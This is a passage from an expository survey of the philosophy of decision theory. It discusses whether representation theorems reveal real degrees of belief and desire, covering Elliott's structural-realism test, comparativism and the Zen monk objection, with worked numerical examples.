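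Maurice's rankings and rule fit them perfectly too, so Maher needs some other reason to prefer the probabilities. Simplicity is a better reason for Maher than for a realist, who has to show that the simpler description is more likely to match what is in someone's head. For an interpretivist like Maher, a belief is real if it is part of the best interpretation, and simplicity can help make an interpretation the best.

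Donald Davidson and David Lewis both tried to interpret more than a person's preferences. Davidson argued that we can't work out what a person believes, what they want, or what their words mean without working out the other two. He later used Jeffrey's theory to show how an interpreter could work out all three together, starting from which sentences a speaker would rather have true. Lewis required an interpretation to make a person's behaviour reasonable and to give them, as far as possible, the beliefs and desires they ought to have, given their experience.

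Lewis's requirement can help us choose between representations that fit a person's preferences equally well. Suppose a surgeon has told the husband that four in five patients die in this operation. His bets fit a probability of 0.5 as well as they fit 0.8, but 0.8 makes more sense for someone who has heard the surgeon. Choosing this way is compatible with realism about beliefs and desires, which Lewis took to be inner states that we identify by their typical causes and effects.

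Interpretivists are usually *holists* about belief and desire. Holism can mean that we have to work out a person's beliefs and desires together, or that there is no separate fact about either. The first claim doesn't imply the second. If a boat travels at 12 kilometres an hour downstream and 8 upstream, we need both figures to work out either the boat's speed through the water, which is 10, or the current's speed, which is 2. The current's speed is still a fact about the river, whether or not there is a boat on it.

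### What a representation theorem can't do

Meacham and Weisberg argue against deriving probabilism from a representation theorem. They also deny that such theorems can explain what degrees of belief and desire are, and they consider several claims that might connect a theorem's functions with a person's mind.

The boldest interpretation is that real people satisfy the axioms and that the theorem's functions describe their minds. But people give in to temptations they know are bad for them. Some drive three miles further for petrol that is 10 cents a gallon cheaper, and burn petrol worth more than they save. Many would cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although they would save $10 either way. We could say that these people love a bargain. But if we adjust utility to fit whatever people do, it becomes whatever is left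 of preference after we take out belief, and the claim that people maximise expected utility becomes trivial.

A weaker claim is that the theorem's functions are approximately right. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories, no more complicated in kind, predict choices better. We already knew the things that expected-utility theory gets roughly right, such as that people stake more on what they are more confident of.

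There is no evidence for the weaker claim that if our preferences did satisfy the axioms, the functions would describe our beliefs and desires. People could come to satisfy the axioms in many different ways. Meacham and Weisberg compare this claim to saying that if we were perfect utilitarians, we would have no bodily desires. Perhaps we would still have them, but also have an iron will or be close friends with every creature that can feel. The weaker claim also has no implications for the beliefs people have now.

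Finally, we could define "degree of belief" as the number that the theorem assigns. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a precise replacement for an everyday concept should be simple, exact, fruitful and similar to the original. This definition is simple and exact, but it implies that people who violate the axioms have no degrees of belief. Antirealists also need evidence that their descriptions help explain what people do.

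In his 2024 book, Elliott accepts that a theorem shows at most that someone behaves as if they had certain beliefs and desires. But he thinks this is no more of a problem than it is in physics. A theorem about momentum shows only that it behaves as if mass and velocity determined it. Physicists already have a theory of how momentum, mass and velocity are related, and they use the theorem to explain how numbers can represent these quantities, not to prove that mass exists. Ramsey likewise began with "a general psychological theory" that he thought fairly close to the truth. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* similarly traces some of the confusion about Ramsey to a failure to separate measuring belief and desire from justifying claims about what makes them rational.

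This answers the charge that the theorem proves too little, but it means the measurement is only as good as the theory behind it. Expected-utility theory could be unrealistic because it is too precise or because its rule is wrong. Elliott is less worried about precision. Suppose the cook's valuation of "mixer if it rains, towel otherwise" implies a probability of ⅓ for rain, but she values "pan if it rains, whisk otherwise" at 2.2. With the pan worth 4 and the whisk worth 1, this implies a probability of (2.2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.4. No single number fits both valuations, but we can still say she values bets on rain as if its probability were between ⅓ and 0.4.

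If the rule itself is wrong, Elliott has three suggestions:

- The rule may describe how beliefs ought to affect preferences. The numbers would then represent the part that a belief should play in someone's choices, even if it doesn't always play it.
- The rule may capture the core of our everyday understanding of belief and desire, as Lewis might say. That understanding can tell us what we mean by "belief" without being a perfect account of how people choose.
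- We may be able to replace the rule. In *prospect theory*, which Tversky developed with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people multiply the value of a prize by a weight that depends, as in rank-dependent theories, on both their confidence and their attitude to risk. With further axioms, we can separate the weights into belief and attitude to risk.

Treating the rule as an ideal avoids making it trivial, because people with real beliefs can then fail to follow it. But if someone's preferences don't fit the rule, we need something besides those preferences to identify the belief that should have produced better ones. Everyday understanding, meanwhile, may be too rough to give the ratios that Elliott wants to measure. We ordinarily assume that people stake more on what they are more confident of, but as Meacham and Weisberg note, we don't assume that the amount rises in proportion to their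 confidence. Replacing the rule seems the most promising suggestion, though the numbers for belief will then depend on which replacement we choose.

### Whether only shared features are real

Zynda's weak realism relies on the principle that only what all the rival belief functions share can be real. He thought they would share the order of a person's beliefs, but what they share depends on which functions we compare.

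| Event | p | 9p + 1 | (9p + 1)² | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A six | ⅙ | 2.5 | 6.25 | ⅚ |
| Even | ½ | 5.5 | 30.25 | ½ |
| Certain | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

If we compare only Leonard's probabilities with Maurice's rankings, "even" really does seem to be halfway between the impossible event and the certain one. Elliott then squares Maurice's rankings and has the decision rule take the square root first. On his scale, "even" is less than a third of the way up, so the three scales agree only on the order of events. If the rule uses 1 − p, they no longer agree on the order either. The functions in the table still agree about which events are equally likely, but the husband's possible probabilities don't agree even on that. His wife's death and survival are equally likely if each has probability 0.5, but not if the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

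Applied consistently, the principle therefore leaves almost nothing. Anyone who accepts this result would also have to accept that almost nothing is left of length. When we lay two planks end to end, we add their lengths in metres but multiply them in schmetres. Addition is not common to both scales, but in metres it still represents the real fact that the two planks together are as long as a third.

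Elliott also thinks that the principle starts with the wrong question. Beliefs are not functions, so we should ask which properties of a function correspond to something in the person, rather than which are real. The answer depends on the format. We could repair Zynda's principle by comparing only belief functions that work with the same rule. But under the expected-utility rule, all such functions agree on ratios as well as on order if the person's preferences are rich enough, so the repaired principle doesn't support the view that only order is real. Elliott allows that by "purely ordinal" Zynda may have meant a notion that we can express without numbers, which would be compatible with more structure than order alone.

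### Numerical, scalar and structural realism

Elliott divides realists by how many descriptions of a person's state of mind they accept as equivalent. The table compares five alternatives with a description that uses probabilities, constant values and the expected-utility rule.

| View | Probabilities times 10 | Maurice's 9p + 1 | 10 to the power p | Nora's p² and taste for risk | Husband's 0.8 and varying value of money |
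|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical realism | different | different | different | different | different |
| Scalar realism | same | different | different | different | different |
| Structural realism | same | same | same | different | different |
| Constructivism | same | same | same | same | same |

*Numerical realists* think that at most one set of numbers can correctly represent a person's beliefs. This is most plausible for someone with definite numbers in mind, such as a person filling in a table of probabilities, but even they could write percentages instead without changing their opinion. Elliott suspects that degrees of belief are patterns of connections in the brain, which we identify by how they normally respond to evidence and affect behaviour. Nothing in such a pattern need correspond to the digits we write down. Elliott quotes Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, who say there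 is nothing "0.69-ish" about a degree of confidence.

*Scalar realists* accept a change of unit but nothing more. Their best argument is that if we can change the unit of utility without changing what it represents, we can do the same for belief. They reject Maurice's rankings because putting them into the ordinary rule produces different preferences. Joyce seems to allow a little more, since he would accept 9p + 1 but not powers of 10.

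*Structural realists* object that scalar realists keep the rule fixed while changing the scale. If we switch from metres to schmetres, we also have to rewrite Hooke's law, but nobody thinks the spring has changed. Likewise, we can record beliefs differently and rewrite the decision rule to match.

Constructivists can ask why we should stop there. Nora's description also gives the right preferences, as does the husband's with a probability of 0.8, and no choice could be evidence against either. This is the best argument for constructivism, and it challenges structural realism in particular, because a structural realist who accepts Maurice's rule can't reject Nora's just because it looks unfamiliar.

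### Elliott's test

Elliott therefore proposes a test that compares whole theories instead of single people. A decision theory, in his sense, consists of a decision rule and a list of the belief functions and desire functions that it allows. Each combination of the two produces a set of preferences. Two theories have the same structure if we can match their belief functions with each other, and their desire functions with each other, so that three conditions hold:

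- *Independence*: each theory allows any of its belief functions to go with any of its desire functions.
- *Conversion value by value*: one fixed formula converts the numbers for belief, whatever the event and whoever the person, and another does the same for desire. Either formula can leave the numbers as they are, but neither can give two different numbers the same new value.
- *Same preferences*: each combination in one theory produces exactly the same preferences as the matching combination in the other.

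Two descriptions of a person then say the same thing if they match in this way.

Springs show why the conditions matter. We can stretch a stiff spring or a soft one by the same distance, so stiffness and distance can vary independently. When we switch to schmetres, 2 metres becomes 4 schmetres whichever spring we stretch, and the rewritten law gives the correct force for every combination.

Now suppose we multiply each distance by the stiffness of the spring and record every stiffness as 1. If we stretch two springs by 2 metres each, and their stiffnesses are 5 and 10 newtons per metre, we record the distances as 10 and 20. Multiplying these by the recorded stiffness of 1 gives the correct forces, 10 and 20 newtons. But no formula for converting distances could turn 2 into both 10 and 20. Although this system predicts every force, the numbers recorded as distances are a mixture of distance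 and stiffness.

### Which descriptions pass

Maurice's description passes. Suppose Leonard's probability for "even" is ½ if the die is fair and ¾ if it is loaded, and he may value a prize at 5 or 7. Maurice values the prize as Leonard does, but his corresponding rankings for "even" are 5.5 and 7.75. Each man can either win the prize if the roll is even or take a sure thing, which Leonard values at 3 and Maurice at 27.

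| Probability of "even" | Value of the prize | Leonard's value for the bet | Maurice's value for the bet | Choice of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | sure thing |
| ½ | 7 | 3.5 | 31.5 | bet |
| ¾ | 5 | 3.75 | 33.75 | bet |
| ¾ | 7 | 5.25 | 47.25 | bet |

If we change only Leonard's belief, we have to change only Maurice's ranking for the two to still have the same preferences. The same goes for desire. Their representations therefore correspond even when belief or desire changes, which is more than the agreement on one set of preferences that first made Maurice look like a rival to Leonard.

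The multiplicative rule, which uses 10 to the power p, passes for the same reasons. Its restrictions on belief also match the usual ones. Beliefs have to multiply under this rule, just as probabilities have to add, so that the value of an act doesn't depend on how we list the events. Beliefs also have a lower limit of 1, which corresponds to the lower limit of 0 on probabilities. If beliefs could be on both sides of 1, the rule would allow preferences like those of the walker with the umbrella, who seemed to have a negative belief.

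Nora's description fails because three things can vary in her theory and only two in Leonard's. Her preferences would change if she kept her beliefs but lost her taste for risk, whereas Leonard has no separate attitude to risk that could change. The natural way to fit expected-utility theory into hers is to treat it as the special case in which people are neutral about risk, with r(x) = x. Leonard then matches someone with his own probabilities and a neutral attitude to risk, so he and Nora are in different states of mind.

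Elliott also considers treating Nora's belief function and her risk function together as a more detailed account of what Leonard's probabilities represent, since the square root of p² is p. On this reading, the pair corresponds to Leonard's belief and her p² represents only one component, so her belief function still doesn't mean what his does.

We can't settle the matter from the numbers alone. Imagine a fourth character, Owen, whose beliefs we also record as p², under a rule that always takes the square root. Owen has no attitude to risk that could vary. His ¼ for "even" is just another way to write Leonard's ½, so he passes, though his calculations could be identical to Nora's. To learn whether someone is more like Nora or Owen, we would have to find out whether their attitude to risk can change while their confidence stays the same. For example, they might bet more cautiously when anxious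 but make the same forecasts.

The husband's description with a probability of 0.8 fails more simply. It changes 0.5 to 0.8 for death and to 0.2 for survival, so no single formula converts the beliefs. Sometimes there is a formula for the beliefs but not for the desires. If the original probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, a formula could turn them into 0.8 and 0.2. To keep the preferences the same, we would have to multiply the value of money by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 if his wife dies and by 0.4/0.2 = 2 if she lives. A value of 100 for $100 would then become both 75 and 200. Changing the probabilities always makes the multipliers unequal, because both sets of probabilities add to 1, so if one goes up another must go down.

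A theory in which value depends on the state also covers people whom Savage's theory excludes, including the walker, so Savage's theory matches only the part of it in which each consequence has the same value in every state. The husband's description lies outside that part.

### Whether the test assumes independence

The test seems to give realists the reason they need to accept Maurice's rule and reject the others. But that reason depends partly on the assumption that belief and desire can vary independently, which some holists deny.

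Jeffrey's theory shows that the assumption matters. The job applicant gives an offer a desirability of 1, the average of 1.5 for the permanent job and 0.5 for the temporary one. If she comes to think the permanent job three times as likely as the temporary one, the desirability of an offer must become ¾ × 1.5 + ¼ × 0.5 = 1.25. She can't combine her old desirabilities with her new probabilities, so Jeffrey's theory fails the independence condition even without a comparison to anything else. If her four results were the most specific propositions, we could apply the condition to their desirabilities alone. But in Bolker's version every proposition divides into more specific ones, so there are no most specific propositions to apply it to.

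We could revise the test by letting the conversion of someone's beliefs depend on their desires, and vice versa. The applicant's even and hopeful descriptions would then count as describing the same state, because the formula for the hopeful probabilities uses her desirabilities. So would the husband's two descriptions, since his new values for money depend on his old probabilities. This would remove most of what separates structural realism from constructivism. A holist who thinks that a person has only one combined state, with no separate facts about belief and desire, has no reason to object to this, so the test can't show that such a holist is wrong.

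Elliott aims to say what realists are committed to, so the case for independence has to come from elsewhere. Ordinary experience provides some of it. A weather forecast can make us more confident of rain without changing how much we mind getting wet, and hunger can make us want an omelet more without changing what we believe about the egg. Wishful thinking shows that desires can influence beliefs, but it is not a strong objection, because independence requires only that different combinations of belief and desire are possible.

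Holists like Lewis can accept most of this. They may say that nobody who has just smelled a rotten egg could count as nearly certain that the egg is good. But this restricts which beliefs can go with which evidence and leaves open how much the person wants an omelet.

### Whether the test allows too much

The conversion formulas can be strange. Suppose we swap 0.2 and 0.8 wherever they occur as probabilities, leave all other numbers alone, and have the decision rule swap them back. The new representation passes the test, although someone who thinks rain very likely now gets a lower number than someone who thinks it as likely as not. Elliott accepts such results, and points out that two ways of representing length needn't agree on which of two lengths gets the higher number.

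The swap is inconvenient but harmless as long as we use it for everyone, because anyone who knows the formula can recover the original numbers. It would be different if we had to know what a person wanted before we could recover their beliefs, as we do with the applicant.

In his 2024 book, Elliott does require the relations that we measure to be natural ones. He points out that we could otherwise assign numbers to lengths at random and then define a relation that holds between two lengths whenever the first has the larger number. The numbers would represent this relation perfectly, but the relation would be of no interest. The requirement still allows the swap, which is an odd way to represent a natural relation. But it also means that the test alone can't show whether the theory we started with describes anything real.

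The test also relies on judgement when two theories have different parts. To compare Savage's theory with one in which value depends on the state, we have to decide which consequences correspond. Elliott matches $100 in Savage's theory with $100 in every state of the other theory. He admits that he sets no formal limit on such matches and that artificial ones might give different results, but he would dismiss those as curiosities. Savage, however, told Aumann that $100 with a living wife and $100 with a dead one are different consequences. This disagreement doesn't matter in the husband's case. Even if we count two consequences, one description values both at 100 and the other values them at 62.5 and 250, so no single formula can convert the values.

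A psychologist might instead complain that the test leaves out how people arrive at their preferences. Elliott regards multiplying and then adding as only one way a mind could come to follow the expected-utility rule. If Leonard's brain did this while another person's raised numbers to powers and multiplied them, the test would still count their beliefs as the same. That is reasonable if a degree of belief is a state that responds to evidence and combines with desire in a certain way, just as a mercury thermometer and a digital one can register the same temperature. But the two people might take different amounts of time to decide, or make different mistakes when tired, and a psychologist could observe those differences.

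## Whether belief can be measured without desire, or desire without belief

If belief and desire can vary independently, we might hope to measure each on its own. Elliott distinguishes two ways to explain the numbers we assign to beliefs. *Epistemic* approaches use only relations between beliefs, such as being more confident of rain than of snow. *Decision-theoretic* approaches use the way beliefs and desires together produce preferences. Elliott prefers decision-theoretic approaches, but an epistemic approach would let us measure the beliefs of someone who wants nothing.

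### Numbers from comparisons of confidence

The simplest epistemic approach is *comparativism*, the view that all facts about someone's degrees of belief depend on their comparative confidence. For comparativists, someone is 40 per cent confident of an event because of where it stands in their ranking of events. Stefánsson (2016) argues in *What Is ‘Real’ in Probabilism?* that comparative beliefs are psychologically real and don't reduce to anything else, but that numerical degrees of belief are not real in this way.

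Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, gives several reasons to start from comparisons, including that people often have no opinion about which of two things is more likely. For example, he does not think copper is more likely to pass a certain price than nickel is to pass another, but he does not think it is less likely or equally likely either. A ranking can leave the two uncompared, but a probability function gives each a number, so it has to rank one higher or treat them as equal. Konek adds that if our evidence is thin, our opinions arguably ought to have such gaps.

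De Finetti conjectured that any complete ranking that meets his requirements fits at least one probability function. As Konek reports, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved him wrong in 1959. Suppose that five people are in a race, and someone makes these comparisons:

| More confident that the winner is | Than that the winner is |
|---|---|
| Ann | Bo or Di |
| Cy or Di | Ann or Bo |
| Bo or Ed | Ann or Di |
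| Ann, Bo or Di | Cy or Ed |

A complete ranking can include all four comparisons and still meet de Finetti's requirements. But no probabilities for the runners can match that ranking, because those in the left column would have to add up to more than those in the right. The two totals must be equal, since Ann, Bo and Di appear twice in each column and Cy and Ed appear once.

In 1976, Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti found conditions that rule out such cases. They considered a ranking of lists of events, where the same event can appear on a list more than once. We can think of one list as ranking above another if we expect more of its entries to come true. Their conditions are:

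- The ranking is complete and transitive.
- No list ranks below the empty list, and the certain event ranks above it.
- Adding the same entries to two lists never changes their order.
- If one list ranks above another, then after we copy both lists enough times, some number of copies of the certain event ranks between them.

The third condition rules out the comparisons about the race. It lets us combine the four entries on the left into one list and the four on the right into another, and it requires the first list to rank above the second. But both lists name the same runners the same number of times, so neither can rank above the other.

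These conditions have the same form as those for measuring length by laying rods end to end. Suppes and Zanotti proved that a ranking of lists meets them exactly when we can number the lists so that higher-ranked lists get larger numbers and a combined list's number is the sum of its parts' numbers. Only the unit is arbitrary, and if we set it by giving the certain event the number 1, the numbers for single events are probabilities.

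A ranking of single events therefore determines the probabilities if it extends to lists in exactly one way. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* points out that a ranking which only puts rain above no rain has many extensions, although Suppes and Zanotti wrote as if any extension were enough.

Suppose that four clubs could win a league. A fan is equally confident in Albion, Rovers and Wanderers, and as confident in United as in any two of the others together. If Albion, Rovers and Wanderers each have probability x, United has 2x. The four probabilities add up to 5x, which must equal 1, so the only probabilities that fit are ⅖ for United and ⅕ for each of the others.

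We can't divide the possible results into equally likely groups in this case, but we can still compare lists. A list that contains United five times ranks equally with a list that contains the certain event twice, so United has a probability of ⅖. The comparativist can therefore explain what it means to be 40 per cent confident in United without mentioning preferences.

### The same ranking with different numbers

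The trouble is that many rankings of events fit more than one probability function. Two other fans, Priya and Quinn, have these probabilities:

| Fan | Rovers | Albion | Wanderers | United |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Quinn | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Each club is more likely to win than all the weaker clubs put together. So when we compare two events, the more likely one is the one that contains the strongest club belonging to only one of them. This rule gives the same answer for both fans, so they rank all events the same way. The probability that Rovers win could be anything between 0 and ⅛ without changing this ranking, as long as we adjust the other probabilities to match.

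Yet the two fans can make different choices. Suppose each can choose between a bet that gives a prize worth 1 if Rovers win and a sure prize worth 0.025. The bet is worth 0.02 to Priya, so she takes the sure prize, but it is worth 0.03 to Quinn, so he takes the bet. If they want the prizes equally and both follow the expected-utility rule, only a difference in belief can explain their choices, and comparativism seems to rule out such a difference.

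*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* calls probabilities *ordinally determined* if no others fit the same ranking of events, and *ordinally underdetermined* otherwise. Its argument against relying on comparisons alone has four premises:

1. Confidence is a psychological quantity that helps to explain preferences through the expected-utility rule.
2. If only one probability function fits someone's preferences under that rule, the ratios of its values are meaningful.
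3. Some possible people have preferences that fit only one probability function, although their ranking of events fits several.
4. The best explanation of what makes the ratios meaningful for those people involves the connection between confidence and preference.

Some meaningful ratios of belief therefore depend on preference. The first premise assumes realism, so the argument isn't aimed at constructivists. The second premise follows from the earlier result that, under the expected-utility rule, any belief function that fits such preferences is a multiple of the probability function.

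The third premise requires a new theorem, which treats preference and confidence as two basic relations and connects them by Savage's condition that people prefer to stake a prize on the event they are more confident of. Joyce's 1999 theorem also has two basic relations, but its conditions on confidence determine the probabilities without using preference. The new theorem places almost no direct conditions on confidence, except that the person must be exactly as confident in some event as in its negation.

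We can use that event to check that the available prizes are equally spaced in value. Bets with those prizes then give exchange rates between states. A further condition keeps the rates consistent, so that converting between two states through a third gives the same result as converting directly. The theorem is that exactly one probability function fits the preferences, and that it also fits the confidence ranking. Real people may not meet the conditions, and reason doesn't require them to, but the argument requires only that a person who meets them is possible.

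Three such people are supporters at a football match. All three are at least as confident of a home win as of any other result, and more confident of a draw than of an away win. The last column shows how much a prize on an away win must be worth to match a prize worth 1 on a home win.

| Supporter | Home win | Draw | Away win | Matching prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ½ | ⅓ | ⅙ | 3 |
| Second | ½ | ⅜ | ⅛ | 4 |
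| Third | ½ | ⅖ | 1/10 | 5 |

The supporters all rank events about the match the same way, as would anyone who gave a home win a probability of ½ and an away win a probability below ¼. But each supporter has a different exchange rate between a home win and an away win. By the theorem, only one probability function fits each supporter's preferences, so we can't explain the different rates by giving the supporters the same probabilities and different utilities. The ratio of 3 to 1, 4 to 1 or 5 to 1 must therefore come from something other than their shared ranking.

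The fourth premise doesn't make belief a lesser kind of quantity. We can explain ratios of length without mentioning anything else, but many physical quantities are like belief in that we can't. Putting two equally dense blocks of metal together doesn't produce something twice as dense, so we explain ratios of density through mass and volume. Similarly, doubling someone's confidence in a state doubles the weight of what they would get in that state. Explaining density this way doesn't make it less real or show that mass and volume come first, because we could equally well start with density and mass and derive volume.

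### What comparativists can add

Comparativists can reply that the argument uses too few comparisons. People also compare *conditional* confidence, such as how confident they would be of an away win if they learned that the home team hadn't won. For the first supporter, this probability is ⅙ divided by ½, or ⅓, which equals the probability of a draw. If x is the probability of an away win, the supporter's equal confidence in the two implies that

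x/½ = ½ − x,

and x must be ⅙. This one additional comparison determines all the first supporter's probabilities.

Conditional comparisons don't distinguish the other two. Both are less confident of an away win given no home win than of a draw, and they agree about every other conditional comparison too. Any probability of an away win below ⅙ produces the same conditional ranking. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* concludes that moving to conditional confidence shifts the problem without solving it.

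Another possible addition is a basic relation of *independence*. Two events are independent for someone if learning that one happened wouldn't change their confidence in the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. For example, a commuter might be equally confident that each of two trains will be on time, and as confident that both will be on time as that at least one will be late. If the commuter also considers both trains being late the least likely of the four possibilities, each train could have any probability between ⅔ and ¾ of being on time. But if the commuter also takes the trains to be independent, the square of that probability must be ½, so the probability is about 0.71.

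Elliott thinks approaches that combine several basic epistemic relations are underdeveloped and poorly motivated. He objects partly that they add structure only to explain ratios that the connection with preference already explains. This is a reasonable objection to treating a ranking of lists with repeated entries as a basic part of the mind. It is less convincing against independence, because we need judgements of independence anyway to explain how people learn. For example, a commuter who hears that the first train is late has to decide whether this is evidence about the second. However, independence doesn't separate the second and third supporters either, since no two uncertain events about the match alone are independent for them.

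To separate the second and third supporters, a comparativist could add finer possibilities. The chance of three heads in three tosses of a fair coin is ⅛, so the second supporter should be as confident of an away win as of three heads, and the third less confident. Savage's theory always includes comparisons of this kind, so it never leaves the probabilities underdetermined. Such comparisons also let comparativists explain differences in confidence. Adding an away win to a draw gives something as likely as a home win, so the gap between a home win and a draw equals the supporter's confidence in an away win. No result of the match has a probability equal to the gap between a draw and an away win, but a suitable combination of a draw and some coin tosses would.

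Someone can have opinions about a match and none about coins, so comparativists would have to show that everyone with meaningful ratios of belief has a sufficiently rich ranking. Even infinitely many possibilities wouldn't guarantee such a ranking. For example, someone may recognise that a secret number could be any whole number, but be sure that it is 7 or 12 and think 12 more likely. Any probability below ½ for 7 then fits their ranking.

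Comparativists could instead deny that the second and third supporters have precise degrees of belief. Each supporter's belief in an away win would then cover the whole range of probabilities below ⅙. But this range allows any exchange rate above 3 to 1, so it can't explain why the second supporter trades at exactly 4 to 1 and the third at 5 to 1. Comparativists would need another source for the difference, and the obvious candidate is belief.

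A related problem is whether comparativism can explain comparisons of confidence between people. Stefánsson thinks it can, but Elliott (2022), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, argues that it can't. If two people have rich rankings, we might compare what share of the certain event each gives to an away win. But the second and third supporters have the same ranking of the match, so a comparativist who uses only that ranking can't say that the second is more confident of an away win. On a decision-theoretic approach, we can say this because the second supporter needs a smaller prize on an away win than the third does to match a given prize on a home win.

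### The monk who wants nothing

Eriksson and Hájek's Zen monk has no preferences and therefore no exchange rates, so he seems to count against the decision-theoretic approach. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that if such a monk is even conceivable, we can't define degrees of belief in terms of preferences. They propose treating degree of belief as a *primitive* notion, one we understand without being able to define it in other terms.

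The monk is no problem for comparativists, because he can still be more confident of one thing than of another. Konek makes this point about two people in nirvana, who could both be indifferent to everything but differ about which events are more likely.

In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2019) defends the importance of preferences. He imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who have different beliefs but no preferences. Suppose Zee thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the egg in the monastery kitchen is good, and Zed thinks the probability is 0.2. Their present preferences don't reveal this difference, so Elliott accepts that having a belief can't just be a matter of having certain preferences now.

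Elliott thinks it isn't worth arguing about whether even a monk would rather see suffering end than get a kick in the shins. The same problem arises for people with ordinary desires whenever their preferences fit several belief functions, as with the person who had only nine acts to rank. Elliott calls such people "non-denominational" monks.

He also doubts that many theorists ever identified belief with present preference. Ramsey and Savage proposed inferring beliefs from preferences only for people who satisfy their axioms, and both sets of axioms exclude anyone indifferent to everything.

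Lewis's version of interpretivism also uses how a person's preferences would change if they learned something new. This still doesn't distinguish the two monks, who would remain indifferent whatever they learned about the egg. If they have lived similar lives and seen the same evidence, Lewis's requirement that beliefs fit the evidence doesn't distinguish them either.

Elliott solves this by asking what the monks would prefer if their desires changed and their beliefs stayed the same. Suppose each came to value an omelet at 1, toast at 0.9 and an empty plate at 0. Zee would be indifferent between toast and a bet that yields an omelet if the egg is good and an empty plate otherwise. Zed would value the bet at 0.2, so he would prefer toast. We can construct a test like this for any two belief functions by finding an event to which they assign different probabilities and giving some prize a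 value equal to one of them.

Elliott illustrates the idea with a robot that has one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Engineers can hold the first compartment in a fixed state, put the second into every possible state, and record the preferences that result. Each belief state corresponds to a set of possible preference rankings. Complete indifference belongs to every set, so the engineers can't infer anything about the robot's beliefs from it. But different beliefs never produce exactly the same set, so the engineers can identify what the robot believes from the full set.

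Unlike the robot, people don't follow any decision theory perfectly, and their beliefs do more than affect their preferences. For example, an athlete's low confidence can cause a poor performance. Elliott therefore identifies a belief with the state that best plays that belief's whole role in a typical person whose mind is working well, and he gives the connection with preference the most weight. He illustrates this with an imagined belief that has three roles, weighted 3, 2 and 1, where a state must score at least 4 to qualify. The most important role is necessary, because the other two add up to only 3, but it isn't enough by itself.

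He supports this weighting with the example of a child who has every reason to think there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as if there is one. We would say the child believes in the werewolf, so we seem to care more about how a belief affects behaviour than about how well it fits the evidence. The example is persuasive, though it could equally show that we infer beliefs from behaviour because behaviour is easier to observe than someone's response to evidence.

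Elliott's answer shows that the monk doesn't refute every account that ties belief to preference. It is a weaker objection to the view that belief is primitive. Someone who holds that view can agree about what Zee and Zed would prefer, but regard those preferences as effects of their beliefs rather than part of what it is to have those beliefs. But Elliott's account explains why "twice as confident" should have a definite meaning, which calling belief primitive doesn't do.

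The case is clearer if the second and third supporters enter the monastery and lose all interest in prizes. They still make the same comparisons about the match, including conditional ones. But if they became interested in prizes again, one would trade at 4 to 1 and the other at 5 to 1. A comparativist who says their present beliefs don't differ at all has to treat this difference as a coincidence or explain it by something other than those beliefs.

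Comparativists can reason the same way by asking how the supporters would compare an away win with three heads if they thought about coins. But thinking about coins would give the supporters new opinions, whereas Elliott's test changes only their desires. If we can predict that the third supporter would think three heads more likely than an away win, that is presumably because of how confident the supporter already is of an away win.

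### Utility from given chances

The monk's counterpart for desire is an oracle who is certain of everything, including which state is actual. She values each act only for what it yields in that state, so her preferences reveal only the order of her desires. She would choose the same way whether she wanted tea, coffee and milk to degrees 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 0 and −8. Elliott's method applies here too, since we can ask what she would choose if she became uncertain and her desires stayed the same.

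Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method is the usual way to measure desire. It asks people to choose between lotteries whose chances are stated in advance. Suppose a piano is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0. If someone is indifferent between a bicycle and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of a piano and otherwise nothing, the bicycle is worth 0.7. The method assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Its main axiom is that someone who prefers one lottery to another still does when both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfying these axioms determine utility except for its zero point and unit.

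This theory has no belief function because it includes the chances in the description of each option. But a stated chance affects people's choices only if they believe it. Someone who suspects that the organiser cheats may refuse a lottery for a piano because they don't expect to win, and an observer would think they care little about the piano.

People who don't believe the stated chances can still satisfy all the axioms. Suppose a theorist studies an optimist's choices and records utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for a bicycle and 2 for a piano. The optimist satisfies the axioms, but thinks luck favours the better prizes. She multiplies the stated chance of each prize by 1 plus its recorded utility, then rescales the results so that they add to 1.

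| Prize | Recorded utility | Multiplier for its chance | The optimist's own utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 2 | ½ |
| Piano | 2 | 3 | ⅔ |

In a lottery with an even chance of a piano or nothing, the multiplied chances are 1.5 and 0.5, so the optimist thinks she has a ¾ chance of the piano. She values the lottery at ¾ × ⅔ = ½, the same as the bicycle. The theorist also calculates that the lottery and the bicycle are equally good, since ½ × 2 = 1, but concludes that the bicycle lies halfway between nothing and the piano, whereas on the optimist's own scale it is three quarters of the way up.

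This works for every lottery with these prizes. A lottery with expected utility U on the theorist's scale has expected utility U/(1 + U) on hers, which increases with U. This is the freedom Bolker found in Jeffrey's theory, except that the stated chances replace one of the probability functions. The optimist has the strange belief that a coin is likely to land on whichever side wins the piano. But her choices between lotteries are exactly those of someone who believes the stated chances, so we would have to ask her how likely she is to win to find this out.

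Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method assumes what a person's beliefs are instead of inferring them, so it doesn't measure desire without belief. The assumption is often safe, for example with a coin that the person has examined and tossed. Ramsey assumed less, since his method starts from a single proposition that the person believes to degree one half.

### Judging differences in desire directly

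A more radical way to measure desire without belief is to leave out lotteries and ask people how much they prefer one thing to another. A cook might judge that going from a tea towel to a jug would matter to her as much as going from the jug to a frying pan. Her desire for the jug is then halfway between her desires for the other two, and we can say this without referring to chances.

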